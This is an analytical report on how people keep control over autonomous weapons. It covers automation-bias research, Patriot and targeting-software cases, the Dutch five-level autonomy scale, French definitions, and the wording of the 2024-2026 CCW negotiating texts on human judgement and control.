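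Accidents cannot show how common either mistake is, because nobody investigates the many occasions when an operator trusts a machine and turns out to be right. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; final version 2024) reports the largest experiment on the question in a military setting. It tested 9,000 adults in nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. Respondents tried to identify a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The comparison with a human analyst was important because people who change their answers may simply trust advisers of any kind.

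Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust the algorithm, while those who knew a little tended to trust it too much. This over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and the described competence of the adviser also made a difference. An army that gives its operators a short introductory course could therefore make the problem worse by moving them from distrust to over-reliance.

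Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They emailed 529 students on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey in return for a few bonus points. Compared with 702 people of similar age and education from the nine-country study, the cadets showed less automation bias and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI are a likely reason, but say they cannot prove it.

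There are other possible reasons. The cadets were all at an American academy, while the comparison group came from nine countries and had taken part about two or more years earlier, when most people had less experience of AI. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was probably not representative of the average military, though he thought the results suggested that training could reduce the bias. A survey of about twelve minutes also cannot reproduce the conditions in the Patriot control station, where a tired crew watched dozens of tracks and believed that a missile was coming towards them.

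Better machines may not solve the problem. As Kahn and colleagues report, a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made significantly more errors of automation bias with a machine that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Some of the extra trust people place in an accurate machine is reasonable, as Douer and Meyer's model implies, but people also stop checking it and so miss the rare mistakes they were there to catch.

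### Approving targets in Gaza and Iran

In recent wars, software has also proposed targets on land, where people usually have more than a minute to approve them. The Israeli military has used two systems, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets in Gaza, and has used Lavender to search databases of suspected combatants. Early reports said that operators had only seconds to approve each of Lavender's proposals. Kahn and colleagues think that claim is probably wrong. Citing later reporting by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin, they attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the levels of confidence its commanders were willing to accept.

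The most important decision in Gaza may have been where to set the confidence threshold for putting a name on the target list. A commander who accepts a lower threshold gets a longer list with more mistaken names, which leaves more errors for the person approving each strike to catch. That person is "in the loop" whether the threshold is strict or loose, and whether approval takes seconds or an hour.

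The United States uses a system called Maven to combine intelligence and identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, before 2026, twenty people in an American corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes rather than hours or days, and attacked thousands of targets in a short time. Commanders still made the decisions. But the faster flow of information could have given them more time to think about each target or simply more targets to approve, and it is impossible to tell which from the speed alone.

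### Can training and design make supervision work?

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, claims that human-on-the-loop oversight "collapses under realistic operational conditions" and turns into rubber-stamping. The United States was more hopeful in its 2018 paper. Drawing on the Patriot shootdowns, it argued that such failures often result from operator error, which better training and closer adherence to established procedures could prevent. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons accordingly requires realistic testing, operators who understand a system's limits, and an interface that trained people can readily understand. The interface must also show the system's status and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), which studies accidents with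 Tesla cars, airliners and American air defences, similarly recommends a combination of training, design and better processes.

The 2003 shootdowns give this argument some support, because better displays and training might have prevented them without a new kind of weapon or a different position for the human. The F/A-18 might well have survived if the display had clearly warned the tactical director that any launcher brought to ready would fire by itself. If the crew that fired at the Tornado had practised recognising false alarms, they might have waited a few more seconds, and the computer would probably then have corrected itself.

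According to Hawley, the Army then accepted that Patriot could be wrong, added further oversight of decisions to fire, and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. But it did not substantially lengthen the training, and it still moved operators to other jobs before they became truly proficient. In tests of later Patriot software, crews continued to have incidents like those of 2003, particularly when events did not follow the script. Hawley came to doubt that anyone knew what "adequately trained" means for this kind of work. He also complained that the military's requirement for "positive human control" could in practice mean little more than a "warm body" at the control station.

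He thinks the task is possible. Air traffic control centres, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier deck crews stay reliable for long periods in difficult conditions, partly because their members remain wary and expect things to go wrong. Patriot units did not meet that standard in 2003, and he thought they still did not in 2017. He adds that even a generous training budget may not be enough. A general once asked his laboratory how to keep a crew vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Simulators can help, but it is hard to train people for the extreme situations in which their intervention matters most.

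The evidence supports training and better design as ways to reduce automation bias when operators have information of their own and time to use it. It does not show that either makes supervision reliable, and no training can give a sailor more than two seconds for each of ten missiles. For engagements that fast, people have to exercise their judgement earlier. Deveraux (2026) argues that American policy should define appropriate human judgement for the whole engagement process rather than fixate on what an operator can do after activating an autonomous weapon. In the early 1990s, Hawley had warned the Army against relying on Patriot's automatic mode, whose logic engineers had adapted from a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Commanders still used that mode in 2003, when coalition aircraft made more than four thousand flights in the region for every ballistic missile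 that Patriot engaged.

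## The five-level autonomy scale that replaced the terms in the Dutch advice

An operator who approves whatever target a machine proposes is "in the loop", and so is a soldier who finds a target and decides to attack it. The autonomy scale that AIV and CAVV adopted in 2021 separates the two. It has five levels:

1. A human selects targets and starts any attack.
2. The weapon suggests several targets and a human chooses which to attack.
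3. The weapon selects targets, but a human must approve them before the attack.
4. The weapon selects and engages targets while a human supervises it and can override its choices or abort the attack.
5. The weapon selects targets and attacks without further human involvement, following mission goals that people defined when they planned the mission or activated the weapon.

The advisers thought the scale would help both experts and the public, and that it covered every form of autonomy "currently conceivable" in weapons. They wrote that level-five weapons are incompatible with humanitarian law because there is no human control over them, while at the other four levels "a certain form of meaningful human control" remains. They described all four as forms of partial autonomy, which is odd because level one would include a soldier with a rifle.

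### One scale, three verdicts

The scale that the Dutch advisers used in place of the loop terms goes back to Sharkey's book chapter *Staying in the loop* (2016). Sharkey presented the levels to diplomats in Geneva in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018). He had adapted them from research on supervisory control, the field in which Sheridan and Verplank had ranked ten ways of dividing work between a person and a computer.

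Sharkey wanted to know which levels leave a person able to think before an attack. He used a distinction from psychology between automatic reasoning, which is fast and works well for riding a bicycle, and deliberative reasoning, which is slow and easily disrupted by stress or time pressure. Automatic reasoning suppresses doubt and fills gaps with a plausible story. An operator who relies on it may mistake muckrakes being loaded onto a truck for rifles, or may see a man firing a gun and miss the wolf hunting his goats.

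By this test, Sharkey considered level one ideal if the commander knows the situation around the target at the time, can deliberate, and can quickly suspend the attack. He thought level two could be acceptable if the operator properly assesses each option, though people are often tempted to accept the top entry in a ranked list. He rejected the other three levels. He cited an experiment by M. L. Cummings as evidence against level three. It tested an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight, and operators who only had to approve the computer's recommendations became significantly less accurate when those recommendations were wrong.

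In 2019 Amoroso and Tamburrini revised levels four and five. Sharkey's level four gave a human "restricted time to veto" the machine's choice. In their version, a human supervises the weapon and "retains the power to override its choices and abort the attack". The new wording also covers attacks that have already begun, and it closely matches the Pentagon's definition of a human-supervised weapon. But it doesn't specify how long the human has to intervene, so level four includes both a sailor with two seconds for each of ten incoming missiles and an operator who can watch a munition for an hour before it strikes. Sharkey's definition included the shortage of time, which was one of his main reasons for rejecting the level.

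In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control*, the version that the Dutch advisers cited, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2020) warn that ever faster weapons could reduce supervision to a formality while leaving the illusion that a human is in control. The advisers reproduced the revised list of levels without this warning.

The change to level five is more important. Sharkey described an attack "without human involvement", while the revised level has no "further" human involvement, because people have already defined the mission. Amoroso and Tamburrini say it basically corresponds to "boxed autonomy", in which a commander fixes the target criteria, the time period and the geographical limits, and the weapon then operates within those limits on its own. Their example is the Harpy NG, a loitering munition. Level five therefore describes much the same situation as the Dutch "wider loop",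 in which people control a weapon through the decisions they make before activating it.

The earlier lists describe a "program" that suggests or selects targets. The Dutch advisers changed this to a "weapon system" in the English edition of their advice. A program could be software at a headquarters, such as Gospel or Lavender, which propose targets for weapons to attack. Read literally, the Dutch version does not cover such software, although it is now one of the most common ways machines help choose targets.

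The three groups of writers also draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable weapons in different places:

| Level | Closest loop term | Sharkey | Amoroso and Tamburrini | AIV and CAVV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Human selects and attacks | In | Ideal | Normal requirement | Some meaningful control |
| 2. Machine suggests, human chooses | In | Acceptable if the human deliberates | Normal requirement | Some meaningful control |
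| 3. Machine selects, human approves | In | Unacceptable | Allowed by exception | Some meaningful control |
| 4. Machine selects and attacks, human can abort | On | Unacceptable | Allowed by exception, for defence | Some meaningful control |
| 5. Machine selects and attacks within a set mission | Out | Unacceptable | Incompatible with meaningful control | No meaningful control |

The Dutch advisers are the most permissive of the three. Their position on level three is also hard to reconcile with their 2015 statement that an operator who presses a button whenever it lights up has no meaningful control, because that operator is at level three. The level describes what the operator is supposed to do, and we need further facts about time, information and training to establish whether the operator has any control.

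### Different levels for different weapons

In *Filling the Empty Box*, Amoroso and Tamburrini write that the debate had left meaningful human control "little more than an empty box". They argue that human control should act as a fail-safe when a weapon malfunctions, ensure that someone is accountable for unlawful attacks, and ensure that a moral agent, not a machine, makes decisions about people's lives. They then ask what level of control these three functions require in a particular use.

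They reject any single answer for all weapons. A rule that a human must choose every target would forbid guns like Phalanx, even when they fire only at missiles approaching a ship. Setting limits before launch is not enough if civilians can enter the area afterwards. Universal supervision would permit fast offensive weapons whose supervisors have no time to intervene. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore propose "if-then" rules. The "if" part describes what the weapon is for, where it will operate and how it works, and the "then" part specifies the level of control. Levels one and two are the default, and states may agree on exceptions:

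- Level three is enough for an attack on a target that planners have already identified and located, because the operator only has to confirm that nothing important has changed. It is also the minimum for weapons that attack people in places without civilians, such as the high seas or a desert, so that someone can check whether those people are wounded or surrendering.
- Level four may be enough for purely defensive weapons, such as Phalanx, Iron Dome and MANTIS, a German system that protects bases from rockets and shells.
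- The ability to loiter, to learn or to operate in a swarm always counts in favour of levels one and two, because it can make a weapon less predictable.
- Level five is unacceptable, unless the limits on time and area are so tight that each choice of target reliably traces back to a human.

These rules would apply to a loitering munition even over an empty sea, where AIV and CAVV saw few legal problems. A government that wanted to use the munition there at level three or four would have to persuade other states to accept another exception.

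The Brimstone anti-armour missile is harder to classify. If a pilot fires several advanced missiles at a particular line of tanks, the missiles may coordinate so that no two hit the same tank. Each seems to choose its own target, which would be level five, but Amoroso and Tamburrini place the attack at level one because the pilot chose the whole line. They judge differently if the pilot only marks out a "kill box" in which the Brimstone searches for targets, a borderline case for which they would not allow an exception. They report that the original Brimstone, which could operate only autonomously, was incompatible with British rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that let people select targets with a laser.

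This is a sensible way to treat the missile, but, as with the loop terms, someone has to judge whether the pilot had selected a specific group of vehicles or merely an area that contained some. The rules still have an advantage over a simple ban on weapons "out of the loop", because negotiators could write the permitted area, target and purpose into each exception. Amoroso and Tamburrini hope that the prospect of exceptions would make governments less hostile to a general requirement of human control. In a forum that works by consensus, however, each exception would be another item that any government could block.

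The Dutch advisers adopted part of this idea. Citing the Red Cross, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and Amoroso and Tamburrini, they listed possible criteria for regulation, including the nature of the target, the duration and area of use, the presence of civilians, and the user's understanding of the weapon. "Far-reaching autonomy" might be acceptable for shooting down missiles, for example, but is harder to justify against people. However, they did not connect these criteria to their five levels. A naval commander could learn from the list that a short flight over a small area is better than a long flight over a large one, but not whether either requires approval of each target or only a way to abort the attack.

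### Duties from design to deployment

The advisers' other replacement for the loop terms concerns when people exercise control. In chapter 5 of their 2021 advice, AIV and CAVV assign duties to people at each stage of a weapon's life, using a model that the Asser Institute, a Dutch research institute for international law, made for them. The model has three stages: development, procurement and deployment. The text adds the political decision to send a weapon into a particular conflict. For a loitering munition, the duties would be roughly these:

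- Developers decide what the munition can assess, how it presents information and how its operators can intervene. They should test it, design it to reduce automation bias, and make it deactivate itself if it malfunctions or flies for longer or farther than planned.
- The state that buys it should have it tested and certified, and must review whether its use would be lawful, as Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires. It should also reach agreements with the manufacturer that allow it to verify the important criteria.
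- Ministers can limit its use in a given conflict, for example to the sea, to areas outside cities or to defensive tasks, and can rule out attacks on people. The advisers wanted the government's letters to parliament about military deployments to say more about such weapons.
- Commanders decide on a particular use with an understanding of the munition and the surroundings. Operators watch the munition and should be able to intervene, especially if it may kill someone, and the armed forces continue to monitor and maintain it.

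The advisers insist that control should never rest with one person. They also write that the more autonomous a weapon is, the earlier in the process people should exercise control over it. This is the argument for the wider loop without the word "loop", but the process now extends back to the weapon's design. That extension was not entirely new, because their 2015 components of meaningful control already included design, testing and training. The advisers mostly added an account of who should do what.

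The stages help to explain failures like the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, whose causes included the software's design and the crews' training. A label for the operator's position doesn't show these causes, but an investigator can use a list of duties by stage to find the people who could have prevented the shootdowns.

It is less useful for a munition already in flight, when someone may have to cancel the attack. AIV and CAVV say that operators should be able to monitor and intervene, but they do not say whether thorough work at earlier stages can compensate for an operator who cannot. This unanswered question was also the main objection to the wider loop.

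Dividing control among many people also makes blame harder to assign. In 2015 AIV and CAVV rejected the idea that autonomous weapons would leave an accountability gap, but in 2021 they conceded that quite possibly no individual could be held legally liable for a harmful outcome, because everyone involved had performed their own role properly. As a remedy they suggested strict liability for states, under which a government would answer for damage from technical defects even if it had taken every precaution. This would help victims obtain compensation but would require a new treaty.

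### What the levels add, and what they leave unclear

The scale's main benefit is that it separates levels one to three, which "in the loop" had merged. A pilot who chooses an aircraft and fires a homing missile at it is at level one, while an Iron Dome operator who approves the computer's recommended response is at level three. Negotiators who wanted to prevent rubber-stamping could ask for level two, where the operator at least has to compare alternatives. The scale also reduces confusion about which loop a speaker means, since each level is defined by the person's task, whether choosing, approving or aborting.

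In other respects, the levels have much the same problems as the terms they replaced. Patriot moves from level three to level four when its crew switches it to automatic mode. A munition with an abort link moves from level four to level five when the link fails. An officer who launches that munition at four known radars could claim level one, as Amoroso and Tamburrini's pilot can for the line of tanks. The officer, the operator and the critic who disagreed about whether such a munition was "in", "on" or "out of" the loop could disagree in the same way about whether it was at level one, four or five.

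The scale also has no level for machines that set their own objectives and launch themselves, which is what "beyond the loop" originally described. Even at level five, people define the mission. The advisers' claim that the scale covers all conceivable forms of autonomy is therefore true only if such machines are inconceivable for now, yet they are the most extreme case that a ban on fully autonomous weapons is supposed to prevent.

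The Harpy, the advisers' main example of an autonomous weapon in 2015, is hard to place in the new scheme. It fits level five, because people set its mission and it then selects and attacks radars on its own. AIV and CAVV say that weapons at level five have no human control and cannot be lawful. But the same chapter lists the Harpy as semi-autonomous, a class they consider potentially lawful to use and want the Netherlands to invest in. The chapter also keeps their 2015 definition of an autonomous weapon, which the Harpy still meets.

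### The French category

The classification of the Harpy as semi-autonomous comes from France. In January 2020 the French armed forces minister asked the ministry's Defence Ethics Committee for advice on autonomous weapons. The committee's *Opinion on the integration of autonomy into lethal weapon systems* (2021) distinguishes two classes. A lethal autonomous weapon system can change its own operating rules, so it may depart from the limits people set, and it can act without any assessment of the situation by the military command. A partially autonomous lethal weapon system cannot change its rules. After assessing the situation, the command may let it identify, classify, intercept and engage targets within limits of time and space, provided it has safeguards against failure and misuse.

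France therefore classifies weapons by whether they can rewrite their instructions, not by whether a human approves each attack. A Harpy that attacks only radars matching its programmed criteria, inside a set area, fits the French description of partial autonomy reasonably well, although no human is involved after launch.

The Dutch advisers do not seem to have noticed this difference from their own scale, perhaps because they relied on a shortened version of the French definition. The Defence Ethics Committee wrote that a partially autonomous weapon cannot take lethal initiatives "that would result in it altering its functional scope". Jeangène Vilmer, a member of the committee, shortened this to "cannot take lethal initiatives" in his article *A French Opinion on the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* (2021). AIV and CAVV cited the article and wrote that these weapons cannot initiate lethal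 force without human intervention. The committee had ruled out attacks beyond the weapon's instructions, but the Dutch wording appears to rule out any attack that a human has not started, which is why the Harpy fits it poorly.

The example also changed. Jeangène Vilmer names the Harop, another Israeli loitering munition, along with the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, American small-diameter bombs that work together, and the unmanned warship Sea Hunter. The Dutch advisers cite his article for almost the same list, but theirs has the Harpy in place of the Harop. They do not explain the change. They may have confused the two names, or they may have deliberately chosen the Harpy as a clearer example.

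The Harpy might not be acceptable even under the French approach, because a weapon could be classed as partially autonomous and still fail the conditions for its use. The committee wanted emergency deactivation where necessary, and Jeangène Vilmer lists a device for aborting a mission in progress as one condition for using partially autonomous weapons ethically. Under AIV and CAVV's definition of an autonomous weapon, nobody can stop the attack after launch.

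Jeangène Vilmer also raises an objection to his committee's definition. If a fully autonomous weapon is one that can rewrite its own rules, a ban would cover something no army wants, since an unpredictable weapon has little military use. Rejecting such weapons might mainly make partially autonomous ones look respectable. He answers that the committee did not mean to legitimise partially autonomous weapons and made their use depend on conditions, including training, legal review and a clear chain of command. This is a fair defence of the committee's intentions, but under its definition almost all the practical restraint has to come from those conditions rather than from the ban.

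### The call for a ban and the government's reply

By 2021 AIV and CAVV wanted more than the strict distinction between autonomous and fully autonomous weapons that they had asked for in 2015. In 2019 the Dutch parliament had passed a motion by the MP Sven Koopmans that condemned autonomous weapons and called for a binding international instrument on new potential weapons of mass destruction. In May 2021 another MP, Salima Belhaj, proposed that the Netherlands seek a treaty. The advisers complained that neither the motion nor the proposal clearly separated fully autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones.

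AIV and CAVV recommended that the Netherlands actively pursue an explicit ban on developing and using fully autonomous weapons, preferably in a new protocol to the CCW. The protocol could also regulate semi-autonomous weapons and specify the human control required at each stage. They argued that humanitarian law already prohibits fully autonomous weapons, so the protocol would mostly put existing rules into practice. They still opposed a moratorium, which they now also thought lacked international support. Unlike the Red Cross, which rejects any use of autonomous weapons against people, they would allow semi-autonomous weapons to attack combatants if humans kept meaningful control.

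In its 2022 reply, the Dutch government worried that a narrowly defined ban would have little effect and that a broad one could include Patriot and Goalkeeper. The advisers' scale somewhat reduced the risk of including those two systems, since both normally operate at level three or four and the ban would begin at level five. A ban is more likely to have little effect if it follows the French definition, which excludes any weapon that keeps to its programmed rules. Such a ban would not cover weapons like the Harpy, which a ban on level five would prohibit.

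Three years after the 2021 talks, France (2024) again made this distinction in a submission to the United Nations. It proposed a "two-tier" approach that treats partially autonomous weapons separately from fully autonomous ones "operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command". A Harpy launched on a commander's order is not completely outside that chain, so the French description of the fully autonomous class is closer to the old "beyond the wider loop" than to level five.

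## Human judgement and control in the Geneva negotiating texts

When France made that proposal, the GGE had just begun to write a common text. The CCW's member states had given it three years, from 2024 to 2026, to formulate by consensus the elements of an "instrument", a word that left open whether the result would be legally binding. Campaigners had long wanted such a text to require "meaningful human control", and in 2019 states had agreed on the weaker phrase "human-machine interaction". By the end of 2025, the group's draft used neither phrase, nor any of the loop terms.

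### From "meaningful human control" to "human-machine interaction"

The British organisation Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. The word "control" excludes a machine that applies force with no human control, and "meaningful" excludes a person who presses a button whenever a machine prompts them, without understanding what will happen. Article 36 started from these two cases, which it expected almost everyone to reject. The phrase was already a major theme at the first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons, in May 2014 (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015), and many supporters of a ban had proposed it as a requirement.

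The loop terms describe a person's position in relation to a weapon, whereas "meaningful" concerns how well the person can control it from that position. "Meaningful human control" was therefore an improvement, but it did not specify what control requires. Governments could endorse the phrase while disagreeing about whether a person must approve an attack or be able to veto it, as Crootof's three imaginary states do.

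The 2019 guiding principles were worded more cautiously. Under the principle on the human role, "human-machine interaction" should ensure that any use of these weapons complies with international law. States agreed that this interaction may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, and that its quality and extent should depend on the operational context and the weapon's characteristics. The United States, which did not want the talks to focus on control, had used the same phrase in the title of its 2018 paper.

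"Interaction" is a much weaker requirement than "control". A sailor who supervises Phalanx interacts with it, and so does the engineer who writes its software. An officer who launches a Harpy and does not monitor it afterwards has also interacted with the weapon. The principle requires the interaction to produce lawful results but does not specify what anyone has to do.

Four years later, the group's 2023 report was more concrete. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, it concluded that states should limit the types of targets these weapons engage and the duration and scope of their operations, and should train operators adequately. States had therefore accepted some practical limits before agreeing on a term for the human role those limits were meant to protect.

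### "Context-appropriate human judgement and control"

Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired the talks for the next three years. During the second session of 2024 he proposed a "rolling text", a draft that he revised as the talks went on. Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, lists versions from November 2024 and from March, May and September 2025 in its *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. The list also includes a background paper on a new phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". At the September 2025 session, delegations were still debating what the phrase meant, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025).

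The phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" looks like a compromise. American policy calls for appropriate levels of human "judgement" over the use of force, while most other states want "control". The qualifier "context-appropriate" lets a government argue that a gun defending a ship needs less human judgement or control than a weapon flying over a city.

Judgement and control are also different. Judgement is a decision that someone reaches by thinking, for example that destroying a radar is worth the risk to people nearby. Control is the power to make the weapon act on that decision. Requiring both would rule out launching a munition with faulty guidance, even after careful thought, because the officer would lack control. It would also rule out approving every proposed strike by reflex, because the operator would have control but would not be using judgement.

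The 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) states that context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed" to ensure that the use and effects of autonomous weapons comply with international law. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that the chair had just moved the phrase from the part that restates existing humanitarian law to the part on obligations specific to these weapons. Governments that deny that existing law requires human involvement can accept the phrase more easily in its new place, and they can also more easily argue that the requirement is new and that they have not yet agreed to it.

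The word "loop" does not appear in the December 2025 draft, or in the parts of the group's 2026 final report that delegates and commentators have quoted, though those parts are not the whole document. The Dutch advisers dropped the loop terms, but states probably never agreed to use them in the first place. Lawyers, officers and campaigners used the terms to explain their positions, while the people drafting common texts chose other words. The absence of "loop" from one draft cannot prove this, but it is consistent with the Dutch advisers' remark that the terms had not helped international efforts.

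The draft nevertheless contains both ideas behind the Dutch terms. It describes the narrow loop when it characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can find, choose and attack a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. It adds that a weapon still counts if a human set the parameters of its targets, so the Harpy is not excluded merely because its operators programmed its criteria. Most of the controls that the draft then lists, such as limits on time and area, belong to the wider loop, because people decide them before the weapon starts to search.

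### Limits on targets, time and place

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), by researchers from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the Red Cross, gives the most detailed account of how such limits can be used to control a weapon. It divides the measures into three kinds. People can restrict the weapon itself by limiting its targets, operating time, area and effects. They can control the surroundings, for instance by using the weapon only where there are no civilians or by keeping civilians away with warnings and barriers. They can also supervise the weapon and intervene. The loop terms cover only supervision, intervention and the approval of targets.

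Under the December 2025 draft, states should ensure human judgement and control through measures that include these:

- They operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations, in particular the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets.
- They limit the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements the weapon can undertake by itself, so that those responsible can anticipate and control its effects.
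- They make sure that the weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the mission.
- They make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself, or both.
- They confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects, to reduce the likelihood of harm to civilians.

A weapon limited to certain types of targets can still hit other things, because it does not recognise a "tank" or a "radar" as such. It uses force when a set of conditions is met, which Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) calls a target profile. A commander can therefore obey a rule that allows attacks only on tanks and still hit a bus whose heat and shape match the profile, unless the rule also covers how closely the profile has to fit. Article 36 wants rules on the parameters of the profiles and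 duties on the people who use them.

In a working paper of August 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) asked states to go further than the draft and restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military objectives "by nature", such as tanks and warships. A house becomes a military objective only through its location, purpose or use, for example when soldiers fire from it, and may stop being one when they leave. An hour after launch, a sensor can recognise a tank but can hardly establish whether soldiers are still using a house. The draft's phrase "military objects" does not clearly distinguish objects that are military by nature from those that become military objectives in other ways.

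The Red Cross also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. These weapons raise a similar problem, because it becomes unlawful to attack a soldier once he surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight, even though his uniform, body heat and perhaps his rifle are the same as before.

Limits on time and area keep the commander's information from going out of date. The draft connects these limits to predictability by prohibiting the use of an autonomous weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances.

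The rule against a weapon changing its own mission addresses the danger French and Dutch advisers had in mind when they described fully autonomous weapons as ones that rewrite their own rules. Under the draft, such a weapon would breach a limit even if a commander had chosen the area and the hour. At the chair's consultation in January 2026, Acheson heard some observers worry about the word "significantly" in the rule, which leaves room for smaller changes that nobody approves.

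### The two-hour munition under the draft

One case for comparing these limits with "on the loop" is a loitering munition that an officer sends to hunt air-defence radars for two hours over 100 square kilometres. The munition's abort link sometimes fails.

| | "On the loop" | Draft of December 2025 | The officer's munition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Not specified | States should limit it | Air-defence radars of one type |
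| Duration | Not specified | States should limit it | Two hours |
| Area | Not specified | States should limit it | 100 square kilometres |
| Number of attacks | Not specified | States should limit it | One, if it explodes on impact |
| Changes to its mission | Not specified | No significant change without a human | None, if its criteria are fixed |
| Stopping it | A human can monitor and halt it | Timely deactivation, self-destruction or a similar mechanism | An abort order, when the link works |

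Tighter limits on area and time can greatly reduce the risk. Suppose that other transmitters whose signals match the munition's criteria switch on at random in this region, at an average rate of one per hour in every 400 square kilometres. During a two-hour flight over 100 square kilometres, the munition will meet 0.5 of these transmitters on average. The chance of meeting at least one is 1 − e⁻ⁿ, where n is that average, which gives about 39 per cent. If the officer reduces the area to 25 square kilometres and the flight to half an hour, the average falls to about 0.03 and the chance to about 3 per cent.

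The operator at the ground station is "on the loop" in both flights. The calculation assumes that the risk is the same everywhere, which is rarely true, since a small area next to an airport may be riskier than a large one in a desert. But an officer who has to set an area and a duration must at least find out how the risk varies.

The limit on the number of attacks matters when an operator launches several munitions. If the operator knows of four radars and sends four munitions, each can attack one radar. If the operator sends twelve, up to eight will still be searching after the four radars are gone, and anything they attack will be something the operator did not know about.

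In other respects the draft is less demanding than the table suggests, because it sets no numerical limits. Officers must restrict the quantities it specifies, but they choose the amounts, subject to humanitarian law. A state could comply by setting a limit of 10,000 square kilometres and ten hours if it considered that appropriate to the context.

The measure on deactivation is weaker than "on the loop", which requires that someone can halt the weapon. The draft offers self-destruction as an alternative, so a munition with no radio link could comply by self-destructing after two hours. This would prevent it from lying unexploded in a field or drifting out of its area, but it would not protect a convoy of refugees that reached the radar in the fortieth minute. To address that case, negotiators would have to ask for an abort link in addition to the other limits, which is roughly what Boulanin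 and colleagues mean by supervision.

### Objections to "meaningful" and to "control"

The most familiar complaint about "meaningful human control" is that nobody knows what it means. In *Taming Killer Robots*, a paper published by the US Air Force's Air University, Cook calls the standard "useless, and potentially harmful, without further refinement". Cook would refine it by testing a weapon for time, geography and discernment. Time and geography are also among the limits in the states' draft, so the draft partly overlaps with Cook's proposal.

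"Context-appropriate" is open to the same complaint, because someone still has to decide what the context requires. One reply is that humanitarian law already relies on such words, since proportionality forbids "excessive" harm to civilians and no treaty defines how much is excessive. The reply is partly fair, but armed forces have had decades to work out their understanding of "excessive" in manuals and training. They have much less shared practice in applying "context-appropriate" to a swarm of munitions.

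Other governments object to "control" itself. *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026) reports that the United States refused to accept "human control" at the session of 2 to 6 March 2026 and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The American phrase describes how conscientiously a person has to act, whereas "control" concerns what the person can do. An officer could launch a munition in good faith and with care even if nobody could stop it for the next two hours. Many delegations rejected the phrase as too weak to protect civilians.

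According to Varella, some delegations argued against the language on control because it is not in the existing text of humanitarian law. Pakistan replied that states should judge a safeguard by whether it addresses the problems of this century, not by whether its words already appear in the law. The Red Cross likewise said that the negotiating text should clarify how the rules apply to autonomous weapons and add specific measures. These are good replies if the aim is a new instrument, but they are less effective against a government that sees no need for one.

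Varella connects the American position with a dispute that had begun a few weeks earlier. The AI company Anthropic forbade the use of its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons without human oversight, and the US government designated the company a "supply chain risk" when it would not change its terms. OpenAI then agreed to supply the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. OpenAI's contract reportedly bars the use of its AI to direct autonomous weapons independently wherever law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". This clause restricts very little unless some rule requires human control, and the delegates in Geneva were considering whether there should be such a rule.

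Proposals for "meaningful human command" move the emphasis from the operator to the officers who authorise the weapon's use. The draft already requires something similar, a "responsible chain of human command and control". This emphasis on commanders suits weapons that act too fast for an operator, and it gives a court someone to question. But Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered on 4 March, argues that people can be meaningfully responsible only if they have meaningful control over the weapon. A commander who answers for an attack that he could neither foresee nor prevent is in much the same position as the Patriot officer whom an Army board wanted to reprimand.

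Russia accepts the word "control" but would let each government decide what it means. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, which covers a preparatory meeting in September 2026, the Russian delegate called human control an important element in complying with humanitarian law. He added that states should choose its specific forms and methods, and that he saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Austria's delegate wanted to avoid a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations", which the delegate thought could undermine the law. If each state may define control for itself, agreeing to the term would not make any state accept limits it didn't already want.

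### The final report of September 2026

The group had thirty hours of meetings left when its last session opened on 31 August. The transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that by Thursday the chair had set aside the paragraphs on the human role, which he was treating as a single package, for an informal meeting that evening. He had also removed a paragraph about manufacturing and acquiring unlawful weapons because some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had.

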